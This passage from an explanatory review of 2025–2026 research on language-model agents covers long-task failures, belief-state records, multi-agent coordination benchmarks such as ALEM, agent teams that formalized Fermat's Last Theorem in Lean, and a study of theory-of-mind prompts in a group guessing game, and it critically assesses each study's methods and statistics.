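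Two experts who labelled the same 40 failures agreed moderately well (kappa of 0.61). The model's labels matched one human annotator's more closely (0.84) than the experts' labels matched each other. The model may have picked up that annotator's way of applying the labels, so 0.61 is probably a better guide to how reliable the labels are.

Planning errors were the largest group in every setting, making up 95% of failures with the robot arms, 79% with databases, 75% on websites and 37% on the command line. The robot figure is high largely because the agent wrote out all its movements before the arms began to move, so it had little opportunity to forget anything or miss a change. The label covers both bad plans and slips in single actions, so these figures don't show whether agents need better plans or more careful execution.

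The two models also failed in different ways. Memory limitation accounted for 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2.2% of Claude Sonnet 4's. Claude Sonnet 4 more often missed a failed command or some other change in its environment (32.5% of its failures). One chart caption attributes the same results to GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, apparently by mistake.

Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. This is plausible, since a longer task has more steps to arrange and more facts to retain, but their breakdowns of failures by setting and by model don't show a change with length. They also attribute 27.5% of failures to memory limits, forgetting and false assumptions combined, while their figures for the two models imply about 15%.

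They labelled only 0.1% of command-line failures, and none elsewhere, as accumulation of errors, whereas Sinha and colleagues thought that up to 48% of failures on one benchmark resembled self-conditioning. Much of the difference probably comes from the labelling. If an agent chooses a wrong step and then builds on it for 30 turns, a judge looking for the origin of the failure will label it a planning error.

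### How long a task agents can finish

The current limits of agents differ from the points at which GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 broke down. The best-known measurements of those limits come from METR, a research organisation that times human experts on software and research tasks and then gives the same tasks to models. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reports METR's March 2025 finding that the best models almost always completed tasks that took people under four minutes, but fewer than 10% of those that took over four hours. The length of task that models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

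By late 2026, the strongest agents had passed the four-hour barrier and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Doubling every seven months would alone have made the tasks agents could finish about eight times as long as in 2025.

A 50% success rate is still a low standard for work that someone has to rely on. If errors are independent, the tasks an agent can complete 80% of the time are only about a third as long as those it can complete 50% of the time. Human working time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for an agent, since an hour of human work might consist of ten steps or several hundred.

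A long history in the prompt can also make an agent fail. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a 2025 study of web agents that succeeded on 40 to 50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks came after a long history. The information they needed was still in the prompt, but they lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops. Newer models can probably handle longer histories, but having information in the prompt doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it.

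### Keeping a record of the current state

An agent with a long history has to work out what is true now from a record of what was true at various times. If Red has moved the key four times, the agent's prompt contains five locations, and only the last is current. The belief record in the bomb game spared agents some of this work. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), released in October, presents a much more elaborate version of this record, called PoS.

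The record lists the relevant objects, their current states and the relations between them, with a source and a confidence level for each entry. It also contains the goal, a list of what the agent still has to find out and a list of what it still has to do. The agent works on one item at a time and chooses its actions based on the record instead of the full history.

After each action, the model drafts an updated record. A second call to the same model checks the changes for contradictions, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and for claims that the observations don't support. The agent then reconsiders the draft in light of these objections and saves the result.

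The harness also watches for what Luo and colleagues call belief trapping, in which the agent keeps acting but gets no closer to the goal. It computes a health score from the last eight updates:

health = 1 − *P* × max(*S*, *R*).

*P* is the share of unfinished items that have stayed unfinished throughout, taken from whichever of the two lists has the higher share. *S* is the share of updates that brought no progress, and *R* measures how often the record returned to an earlier state. If no item has been resolved (*P* = 1) and six of the eight updates brought no progress (*S* = 0.75), with little repetition, the score is 0.25, which is low enough for the harness to intervene.

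In one case, an agent had to find out why an online inventory service was slow. It kept searching logs that could not show whether the service was waiting for its database or busy with its own processing. At step 22, the harness prompted it to stop repeating itself and look for evidence that would distinguish the two. After three more unhelpful actions, the agent checked processor activity, which pointed to the service's own processing as the cause. It submitted the correct diagnosis at step 27.

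Luo and colleagues tested three recent models on ALFWorld, on office and data tasks (LOCA-Bench), on faults in computer systems (RCA-100) and on medical cases (ClinDiag). The table gives the results for Qwen3.7-Plus.

| Success rate | ALFWorld | LOCA-Bench | RCA-100 | ClinDiag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 62.7% | 43.6% | 24.3% | 38.9% |
| Best of four other methods | 72.4% | 52.6% | 28.2% | 41.9% |
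| PoS | 88.8% | 56.4% | 38.8% | 45.0% |
| PoS without consistency checks | 73.9% | 44.6% | 31.1% | 44.5% |
| PoS without trap detection | 73.1% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 42.4% |

PoS also scored highest on every benchmark with the other two models, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, though sometimes only narrowly. GLM-5.3 already solved 93.3% of the ALFWorld tasks with the full history, and PoS raised this to 97.0%, which is five more tasks out of 134. Its advantage was larger when there was more to read. On LOCA-Bench tasks with 256,000 tokens of background material, PoS solved 8 to 12 more tasks out of 75 than the best alternative.

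The consistency checks were essential on LOCA-Bench. Without them, Qwen3.7-Plus scored only one point higher than with the full history, and Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 scored slightly lower. An unchecked record is therefore sometimes no more useful than the history it replaces. The checks mattered less on the medical cases, where removing them reduced the number of correct diagnoses by only two to four out of 604.

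Shortening the history without tracking the current state was even riskier. PACE, which condenses the parts of the history it predicts will matter least, scored 25 to 28 points lower on LOCA-Bench than keeping the full history.

On RCA-100 with Qwen3.7-Plus, PoS used about 1.8 million tokens per case, five times as many as an agent with the full history. A useful comparison would give the simpler agent the same token budget. Replies were limited to 512 tokens on ALFWorld and 4,096 elsewhere, which left little room for the kind of reasoning that removed self-conditioning in the running-total task. A record might help less if agents could reason at length before each action.

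An agent with an accurate record can also fail because it lacks the skills for the task. On the LOCA-Bench tasks that involved changing online shops and databases, the success rate stayed between 36% and 41% with all three models. In many of the wrong medical diagnoses, the agent had the right information but did not know enough medicine to interpret it.

### Leaving the probabilities to a program

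The checker in PoS is the same model as the agent, so it may miss the same errors. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) instead keeps the record in an ordinary program, which stores a probability for every possible state of the world and updates it after each observation. The language model chooses the next action from these probabilities alone, without access to the history.

If *b*(*s*) is the current probability of state *s*, the program calculates the new probability of each state *s*′ after action *a* and observation *o* as

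*b*′(*s*′) ∝ *Z*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × Σₛ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*).

*T* is the chance that the action changes state *s* into *s*′, and *Z* is the chance of the observation if *s*′ is the true state. The program then rescales the results so they add up to one. Someone has to supply both *T* and *Z* in advance.

The main test was a standard game with two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other loses 100. Listening loses one point and produces a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. After one growl from the left, the probability that the tiger is there is 85%. Opening the right-hand door would then lose 6.5 points on average (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100). After a second growl from the left, the probability is 97% and opening the right-hand door gains about 6.7 points on average, so listening again after the first growl is better than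 opening a door immediately.

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, played 40 games with each method. It opened a door immediately in every game and won 32, both when it had only the latest observation and when it kept a belief record in prose. With the program's probabilities, it listened another 1.45 times on average and won 38.

This is weaker support than it looks. When Chattopadhayay and Halder reran the same set-up for 25 games, it won 21 (84%), close to the other methods' 80%. In a larger task about breaking into a computer network with 64 possible states, the three methods' scores were too close to tell apart, and the prose record had the highest average. The abstract reports improvements on both tasks over six alternatives, but the experiments covered only two of them and showed a gain in points only on the tiger task.

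Chattopadhayay and Halder also prove that their program keeps the correct probabilities if *T* and *Z* are correct. But suppose the program assumes listening is 85% accurate when it is really 60%. After two growls from the left, it reports a probability of 97%, but the true figure is 69%. Opening the right-hand door then loses about 24 points on average. Because the agent never sees the history, it can't notice that the growls contradict each other more often than they should.

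The breakdown was more obvious when the researchers stopped the program from using what it heard. The probabilities stayed at 50% each, and GPT-4o kept listening until time ran out in 23 of 25 games.

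## Why teams lose shared plans over long tasks

Suppose two agents, Red and Blue, agree that Blue will fetch the key while Red waits by the chest. The agreement exists only as text in their prompts. If it is no longer in Blue's prompt, Red will wait for a key that nobody is fetching. Like a single agent, a team can fail because errors compound, but it can also fail because one member has lost the plan, changed it or never received it.

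*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi et al., 2026) tested how well teams carry out shared plans in ALEM, a survival game released in June 2026. Three agents, a forager, a miner and a warrior, gather materials, make tools and fight monsters across nine levels. A game lasts up to 10,000 turns and ends early if all three die. On each turn, an agent sees its surroundings and chooses one action. It can also send its teammates a message of up to 400 characters and write itself private notes of up to 1,000 characters.

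Some tasks are simultaneous, such as mining a block that breaks only if two or three agents strike it in the same turn. In a handover, one agent starts a job and another has to finish it within a few turns. Other tasks have long-range dependencies, such as when one agent gathers wood that another will need much later for a pickaxe. The game randomly assigns simultaneous and handover requirements to trees, ores, monsters and building sites in each run, so a model can't have memorised them.

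A single setting, α, controls how hard the joint tasks are without changing the map or the number of joint tasks. Raising α from 0.3 (Easy) to 0.9 (Hard) makes more tasks require all three agents and cuts the time limit for a handover from 9–17 turns to 3–6. Agents can attempt jobs outside their role, but their chance of success is 1 − α, or 70% on Easy and 10% on Hard.

The game has separate scores for ordinary progress, such as making a stone pickaxe, and for coordination, which covers achievements that agents earn together. Each score is a percentage of the maximum reward in its category. An achievement counts once per game, no matter which agent earns it.

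### Building a shelter

In the paper's sample game, the forager starts next to a building site that needs two agents. A shelter costs 10 pieces of wood and five of stone. To build one there, the team has to do roughly the following:

1. Gather at least 13 pieces of wood, because a crafting table takes another two and a wooden pickaxe one. One of the nearby trees yields nothing unless all three agents chop it in the same turn.
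2. Place the table and have the miner make the pickaxe. On Hard, the forager or the warrior would fail nine times out of ten.
3. Have the miner dig out five stones.
4. Bring the materials together. If the forager is to hold them, it has to broadcast a request for stone, which stays open for 10 turns. The miner can then hand over one stone per turn.
5. Put the forager and a partner on different sides of the site, both facing it, and have both choose to build the shelter in the same turn.

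The first four steps take dozens of actions whose exact timing rarely matters, but the last step depends on exact timing. An agent sends a message together with its action, so its teammates read the message on their next turn at the earliest, and "build now" would arrive too late. The forager has to propose a later turn and then judge whether its partner has read the proposal and will keep to it. Red faced the same second-order question after messaging Blue about the key.

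Gemini 3.1 Pro's teams earned an average of 7% of the reward available for construction across the three difficulty levels, and no other model's teams averaged more than 2%. Agents trained on the game by reinforcement learning for a billion steps earned nothing.

### Progress without coordination

In the main experiment, each team consisted of three copies of the same model, with no practice at the game. Tessera and colleagues ran 10 games per difficulty level for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, both set to reason at length, and 20 for each open model.

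| Hard setting | Ordinary progress | Coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9% | 9.5% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 7.5% | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 6.3% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 5.1% | 8.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 4.7% | 8.3% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 2.9% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
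| Qwen3.5 9B | 2.6% | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.3% | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.4% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Trained agents (1 billion steps) | 13.6% | 17.6% | 15.3% |
| Scripted team that sees everything | 7.3% | 17.0% | 11.4% |
| Three of the researchers (one game) | 24.4% | 18.9% | 22.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated as well as the trained agents. GPT-5.4 came second of the 13 models in ordinary progress but tied for tenth in coordination, with less than a quarter of Gemini's score. Its agents gave each other materials more often than any other model's did. They could hand over wood without agreeing on timing, but they rarely turned this help into joint achievements.

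A coordination score of 17.5% is close to the human team's 18.9%. However, the humans stopped after 455 turns, when their two hours were up, while games on Hard lasted about 1,140 turns on average for Gemini and about 410 for Gemma 4 31B. Part of Gemini's lead over Gemma may therefore come from surviving longer, which gives a team more chances to earn joint achievements.

The language models' average total score was about 6% at every difficulty level, while the trained agents' score fell from 21.4% on Easy to 15.3% on Hard. Most of the language models apparently coordinated too little for tighter timing to lower their scores much.

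### Messages, notes and reasoning

Tessera and colleagues tested what coordination depends on by removing parts of the harness for the best closed and best open models.

| Coordination on Hard (ordinary progress in brackets) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Full harness | 17.5% (13.8%) | 8.8% (7.3%) |
| No messages | 5.3% (11.6%) | 3.8% (8.3%) |
| No private notes | 13.1% (13.6%) | 8.6% (8.6%) |
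| Minimal reasoning (Gemini) or none (Gemma) | 9.7% (10.3%) | 5.5% (4.6%) |

Without messages, Gemini and Gemma both lost more than half of their coordination score but little or none of their ordinary progress. Gemini's messages were better suited to joint tasks. About 36% were about the timing of an action, compared with 22% of Gemma's.

Gemini often used its notes to plan the coming turns. In one game, an agent planned to complete a handover on turn 9, walk west on turn 10 and give a teammate wood on turn 11. Gemma mostly wrote down positions and health, which its next prompt would contain anyway. That probably explains why losing the notes lowered Gemini's coordination score by four points but barely affected Gemma's.

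Reducing Gemini's reasoning also shortened its messages from an average of 132 characters to 53 and removed nearly all turn-by-turn plans from its notes. Some of the damage therefore came from poorer messages and notes, so the three effects can't be added together.

The researchers also had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, label what the agents wrote. In their reasoning, the Gemini agents considered a teammate's situation, intentions or promises 87% of the time, and the Gemma agents 84%. They differed more in how often they wrote down or shared their plans. When Gemini's reasoning contained a plan, a plan also appeared in its notes or messages 89% of the time, compared with 60% for Gemma. This fits the distinction between literal and functional theory of mind, though the labels record only whether an agent considered its teammates, not whether it was right about them. The comparison is also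 imperfect because the researchers had Gemma's full reasoning but only summaries of Gemini's.

Gemma 4 31B's coordination depended heavily on the information in its prompt. It scored 0.7% on coordination with a full guide to survival and crafting but nothing on joint tasks, and 8.8% when the researchers added the rules for joint tasks and cues during play, such as how many agents a tree requires. The lower score is weak evidence about Gemma's ability to cooperate, because without the cues an agent can't see which trees need a partner. With these additions, ordinary progress fell from 10.1% to 7.3%, probably because agents spent turns on joint tasks instead of their own work.

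### Mixed teams

All six teams that combined different models scored lower on coordination than the average of their members' same-model teams, by a mean of 3.3 points. Ordinary progress was slightly higher in five of the six. Tessera and colleagues suggest that different models may have trouble aligning their plans and ways of communicating.

However, the average is a demanding standard, because a task that needs all three agents depends on the weakest one. A mixed team could score below the average even if its members understood each other perfectly. Three of the six teams scored between their weakest member's result and the average, as one would expect.

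The best evidence that mixing different models in a team is itself harmful comes from a team of Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Gemma models. With Gemini as the warrior, the team scored 5.0%, while the weakest of the three models scored 8.8% when it played with copies of itself. When the roles were rotated so that Gemini was the miner, the mixed team scored 8.6%. Each result is based on only 10 games.

### What eight turns of history can explain

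In ALEM, the history in each prompt covers only the agent's last eight observations and actions, plus the messages and notes from those turns. This rules out some of the reasons single agents fail. The prompt never becomes very long, so an agent can't lose track of the plan among hundreds of old turns. The harness also doesn't summarise old material, so bad summaries can't cause failures. Self-conditioning is less likely too, because a mistake on turn 20 is no longer in the prompt by turn 200 unless the agent keeps copying it into its notes.

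But the short history may also cause failures. Suppose the miner promises on turn 10 to be at the building site on turn 30. By turn 20, that promise has disappeared from every agent's prompt unless an agent wrote it down. Although the prompt includes a warning that notes are their only memory, the agents seldom recorded the past. Words such as "tried" or "earlier" appeared in 9% of Gemini's notes and 7% of Gemma's. The agents also rewrote much of their notes from one turn to the next, so even a recorded promise could be lost at each rewrite.

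ALEM's scores therefore measure how these models perform with this particular memory. A checked record of the current state, like the one in PoS, might help a team keep a plan for longer. Gemma did almost as well without any notes, but it may never have made plans that lasted more than eight turns, so this result doesn't show that it had enough memory.

### The cost of splitting the information

Adding teammates can reduce ordinary progress. Gemma 4 31B scored 12.8% alone and 7.3% in a team of three in the same world, although any of the three could earn each achievement. ALEM's results don't show how much of this loss comes from poor communication, because the joint tasks also make the world harder and take up time.

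Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, isolated the cost of communication in August 2026 with short puzzles that a model can usually solve alone. In each of 32 tasks, two copies of a model received different parts of the information and could exchange up to 50 messages. For comparison, a single copy received everything and had one chance to revise its answer. The collaboration tax is the difference between the average scores, which range from 0 to 1:

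tax = score alone with all the information − score as a pair with divided information.

A model that scores 0.95 alone and 0.60 as a pair has a tax of 0.35, or 37% of its solo score. If the single player is ideal, the tax can't be negative, because a player who sees everything can always choose the answer the pair would have reached. Real models aren't ideal, and in a few cases the pair did better than the single player.

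The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 50 runs per task. When working together, the weakest models lost about half their solo score, and stronger models lost less. Every model lost most on spatial puzzles, less on questions about relations and least on puzzles about satisfying a set of constraints. Agents can easily misunderstand each other on spatial puzzles, for example by counting a grid's rows from opposite ends without noticing.

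Sun and colleagues traced the loss to four stages of the conversation. Suppose Red has the left half of a maze and Blue has the right half:

1. Grounding: every claim should come from information that one of them has. Red fails here if it invents an open square in Blue's half.
2. Querying: at least one agent should ask for a specific fact, such as whether that square is open.
3. Integration: before choosing a route, an agent should set out the facts from both halves together.
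4. Re-derivation: the agent that receives the proposed route should retrace it before accepting.

Successful pairs completed each stage more often than failed ones. Almost all successful pairs avoided inventing facts, and once an agent had made something up, the later stages couldn't correct the answer. Integration was the best single predictor of the size of the tax. Re-derivation added almost nothing to that prediction, because pairs that skipped one usually skipped the other.

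A difficult puzzle could lead to both a bad conversation and a wrong answer, so these patterns alone don't show that the conversations caused the failures. Better evidence comes from an experiment that added one instruction to the prompt for each stage. This removed a substantial part of the tax, and the most useful instruction varied with the type of puzzle. The models could already solve most of these puzzles alone, so the instructions probably worked by improving the conversation.

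Similarly, fewer than 2% of Gemini's and Gemma's messages in ALEM contained a question. Asking questions would also help with the withheld messages in EnactToM. A team can evidently lose information even in a short conversation, before anything has dropped out of a prompt.

### A team that kept its plan

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents worked together for 11 days and produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. The agents rewrote a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the result contains 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

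DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents also duplicated each other's work. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps the plan in a shared record outside their prompts.

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof. An agent working on a hard theorem, A, can prove that A follows from two easier statements, B and C, before anyone has proved either. The platform then lists B and C as open tasks. Two other agents can work on them at the same time without knowing how the first agent used them, and A is fully proved once both statements are proved. This avoids a problem with large shared files, where one agent's edits interfere with another's and force the computer to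 recheck everything that depends on them.

In the project described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, agents wrote the intermediate statements, reviewed each other's statements and proved them. The reviews were necessary because Lean rejects faulty proofs but can't detect that an agent is trying to prove something false. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma. Another agent worked through a case that the reviewer had argued about but not worked through, and found a counterexample before anyone had written a proof involving the lemma.

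The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, occasionally told the agents which parts to prioritise. Peng's group at Columbia University had also designed Prove2Me, so people did more to organise the work than give these instructions.

The platform checked each proof separately and assumed that the statements the proof relied on were true. The team later recompiled all the theorems outside the platform, then built them as a single project. Two independent checking programs accepted the proof, and one confirmed that the proof's final statement was the intended one.

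This is strong evidence that a team of agents can follow a plan for days, but much weaker evidence about theory of mind. These agents had several advantages that ALEM's agents lacked. No two of them had to act at the same moment, and a theorem stayed proved however long the others took to use it. Every agent could look up what the team had done, so it seldom had to work out what a teammate knew. Agents also didn't have to trust a teammate's proof, because Lean checked it.

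The shared record didn't prevent all wasted effort. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. The change from failure to success was also observed in only one comparison, and there was no controlled test of which feature of the platform mattered.

Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports a later run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof without this platform. They took 28.7 hours, and no researcher directed them. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and recorded finished work in an ordinary database, and an automatic grader checked each proof they submitted. The lead received 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each with encouragement to continue.

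The new team used a third as many tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long, but it had a considerable head start. The researchers supplied 47 lemmas from the first proof, the necessary definitions and a list of 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones toward it), so the agents didn't have to find the main steps of the plan. The agents also ran on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, while the August team used a model roughly comparable to Fable 5.1. The August team might therefore still have failed if it had been given only a database and a lead.

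## How prompts change coordination without communication

The teams in ALEM coordinated much worse without messages. Agents that can't communicate have to coordinate through the results of their actions. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested whether a theory-of-mind prompt, which tells agents to consider what the others might do, changes how a group of these agents behaves.

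Ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. No agent sees another's number or knows how many others there are.

In *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation*, Roberts and Goldstone (2011) designed the game for human players. They compare it to a potluck dinner, where guests decide separately how much food to bring. In groups of 10 to 17, players settled into different roles, some reacting more strongly to the feedback than others. These groups found the target faster when their players' reactions varied more. This was not true of groups of two or three.

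### Why identical agents get stuck

Suppose the target is 55, as in Riedl's (2026) example on the paper's project page. All ten agents guess the midpoint of the range that the feedback has left open.

| Round | Each agent's guess | Total | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 250 | Too high |
| 2 | 12 | 120 | Too high |
| 3 | 6 | 60 | Too high |
| 4 | 3 | 30 | Too low |
| 5 | 4 | 40 | Too low |
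| 6 | 5 | 50 | Too low |
| 7 | 6 | 60 | Too high |
| 8 | 5 | 50 | Too low |

By round 6, every agent has seen that 5 is too low and 6 is too high, and there is no whole number in between. If all ten react the same way each round, the total keeps swinging between 50 and 60. Ten agents that all guess the same number can only hit a target that is a multiple of ten.

Agents that react differently can escape. Suppose that after round 6, three agents go up to 6 while the other seven stay at 5. The total is 53, which is still too low. If only two more then go up to 6, the total is 55.

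Random variation can also break the deadlock. If every agent tossed a coin each round to choose between 5 and 6, exactly five would choose 6 about a quarter of the time, and the group would have a 94% chance of hitting 55 within ten rounds. So a success doesn't prove that the agents took on roles or thought about each other. In Riedl's preliminary experiments with GPT-4.1, raising the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's choices are) from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about half. Each extra agent lowered the odds by about 8%.

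### Synergy and redundancy

Riedl uses information theory to find out how the agents' guesses relate to each other. The mutual information I(*X*; *Y*) is the number of bits of information that *X* provides about *Y*. Learning the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit.

Take a smaller game in which two agents each choose 5 or 6 at random and the target is 11.

| First agent | Second agent | Total | On target? |
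|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | No |
| 5 | 6 | 11 | Yes |
| 6 | 5 | 11 | Yes |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | No |

If you see only one agent's number, you learn nothing about whether the pair hit the target, because the chance is still 50%. If you see both numbers, you know the answer, which is one bit of information. Computer scientists call this relation "exclusive or", or XOR, because the answer is yes if one agent or the other chose 6, but not both. The whole bit is synergy, which is information available only from the two numbers together.

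Now suppose the agents always choose the same number, so the total is either 10 or 12. You can work out from either number alone whether the total is too low or too high. That bit is redundancy, meaning information available from each number by itself.

Partial information decomposition divides what two sources reveal about an outcome into four parts:

I(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) = Un₁ + Un₂ + Red + Syn.

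Un₁ is what only the first source reveals, and Un₂ is what only the second reveals. The data provide just three quantities, I(*X*₁; *Y*), I(*X*₂; *Y*) and the joint information, so researchers need an extra rule to determine the four unknowns. One of the two rules Riedl used sets redundancy to the smaller of I(*X*₁; *Y*) and I(*X*₂; *Y*). In the XOR game, both are zero, so Red = 0 and Syn = 1. When the agents choose the same number, both are one bit, as is the joint information, so Red = 1 and Syn = 0.

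Synergy describes how agents' choices combine, so it isn't evidence that one agent is reasoning about another. In the XOR game, the agents ignore each other, yet their choices have the maximum synergy.

### Measuring a group of ten

In the main experiment, Riedl labeled each guess "high" or "low" relative to an equal share of the target (5.5 if the target is 55). In the formulas below, *X*ₖ,ₜ is this label for agent *k* in round *t*, and *V*ₜ is the group's error, the total minus the target.

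The first measure, emergence capacity, covers pairs of agents. It is the synergy in what two agents' current guesses reveal about the next guesses of both, taken as the median over all 45 pairs. The second, which Riedl calls the practical criterion, covers the whole group:

*S* = I(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁).

A positive score means that the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the sum of what each agent's guess gives on its own. If all ten guesses carry the same information, the formula subtracts it ten times, so a negative score doesn't rule out synergy.

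A third measure takes three agents at a time:

*I*₃ = I(*X*ᵢ,ₜ, *X*ⱼ,ₜ, *X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁).

A high *I*₃ means that three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error well. Dividing *I*₃ by the uncertainty in that error gives what Riedl calls total stability. *G*₃ is *I*₃ minus the information from the most informative pair of the three agents, so it measures how much the third agent adds.

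Short series of guesses can produce positive values by chance, so Riedl compared each value with values from shuffled data. One method swaps the guesses among agents within each round. This keeps each round's total the same but removes patterns such as one agent always guessing low and another always guessing high. The other method rearranges the data in time, which breaks the link between what agents do now and what happens later. A group's result is significant at the 5% level if fewer than 5% of its shuffled versions score as high. For some tests, Riedl also subtracted the median shuffled value from the real one to correct for bias.

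A separate statistical model tested for roles by estimating whether some agents in a group consistently guessed higher than others or changed their guesses at different rates over the game.

### Three prompts

The plain prompt stated the goal and told agents to start with binary search, the midpoint rule that leaves identical agents stuck. In the second condition, each agent also had a persona, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third condition kept the personas and added a theory-of-mind prompt, which told agents to think through what others might guess and what roles they might be playing, then adapt "to complement the group". Riedl ran 200 groups in each condition using the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1, which much stronger models have since replaced.

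Agents with personas differed more consistently from each other, and those that also had the theory-of-mind prompt differed most. Some agents cited their persona's life in their reasoning, including one that justified a guess near the middle by its experience of "corraling cattle". Neither the particular personas in a group nor their variety had a detectable effect on success.

With the theory-of-mind prompt, agents also reasoned about the group. One chose 8 to cover the lower numbers in case another agent picked 9 or 10.

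The biggest difference was in *I*₃. After correction, it was close to zero with the plain prompt (p = 0.97) and with personas alone (p = 0.85), but clearly positive with the theory-of-mind prompt (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴). *G*₃ was close to zero in that condition, so a third agent added little information beyond what the best pair provided. Riedl concludes that the prompt turned a chaotic collection of agents into a stable group whose members aligned with the shared feedback.

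A group can have a corrected *I*₃ of zero even when its next error is perfectly predictable. Riedl made the correction by shuffling the rounds in blocks of two. If a group's total alternates between 50 and 60, every block contains one low total and one high one, so rearranging the blocks changes nothing and the corrected *I*₃ is zero. Some of the zeros could therefore come from groups stuck in the deadlock.

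### Whether the theory-of-mind prompt helped

The prompt changed how agents' guesses related to each other, but success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

Riedl also looked for a link between synergy and success. Groups stop playing once they succeed, so those that fail have more time to develop complex patterns. To correct for this, Riedl measured synergy and redundancy in the first ten rounds only, and reweighted the data to compensate for the 23% of groups that had already finished. Neither predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both tended to do better (p = 0.014 for the interaction). Riedl interprets this to mean that a group needs agents that pursue the same goal but contribute to it in different ways. Roberts and Goldstone's results for large human groups fit this interpretation well. But Riedl randomised the prompts, not synergy or redundancy,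 so something else may have produced both the patterns and the success.

A mediation analysis estimated that the prompt raised success by 3.4 percentage points through synergy, with a 95% interval from just below zero to seven points. The p-value of 0.053 is just above the usual 0.05 threshold, although the effect is described as significant in an appendix. Since the prompt had no detectable overall effect on success, this is weak evidence that it helped groups find the target.

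On the emergence-capacity measure, significant synergy was also less common in groups with the theory-of-mind prompt (18%) than in plain groups (37%) or groups with personas (44%).

A finer analysis, with three categories of guess instead of two, gave opposite results depending on the baseline. When Riedl removed steady trends over time, the other two conditions showed synergy and the theory-of-mind condition did not (p = 0.99). When Riedl instead removed the behavior of simulated agents that only followed binary search, only the theory-of-mind condition showed synergy (p = 0.025). Riedl considers the second baseline stricter because it excludes patterns that arise without coordination. That argument is reasonable, but the finding can't support a strong claim because it reverses with the baseline.

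The design also leaves the cause of the changes unclear. No condition had the theory-of-mind prompt without personas, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the prompt would work on identical agents. It might not, because if ten identical agents all reason that they should stay because the others will go up, all ten stay. The agents might need personas to reach different conclusions.

The theory-of-mind prompt also told agents to do much of what Riedl then measured. An agent that takes on a complementary role after being told to complement the group is at least partly following instructions. Of the three prompts, only this one told agents to think step by step. Riedl could have tested the effect of this extra reasoning with a prompt to think step by step about the feedback alone.

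### What the pooled test can show

On the practical criterion, about 3.5% of the 600 groups had a p-value below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about 5%, or 30 groups, so these results don't identify any particular group as having synergy. Yet when Riedl pooled the p-values, the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶ in every condition.

Both results can be correct. Riedl pooled the p-values with Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms:

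*F* = −2 Σ ln *p*.

Pooling can detect a tendency too weak to see in one group. If no group has any synergy, *F* for 600 groups should be around 1,200, with a standard deviation of 49. If every group had a p-value of 0.25, none would be significant by itself, but *F* would be 1,664 and the pooled p-value would be about 10⁻¹⁷.

A significant pooled result shows only that at least one group has synergy, not how many do or how strong it is. Since so few p-values were below 0.05, many others must have been moderately low, which suggests a slight shift in many groups rather than strong synergy in a few. That shift could be real but weak synergy, or it could come from a small bias in the comparison with shuffled data, because an error too small to matter in one group adds up over hundreds.

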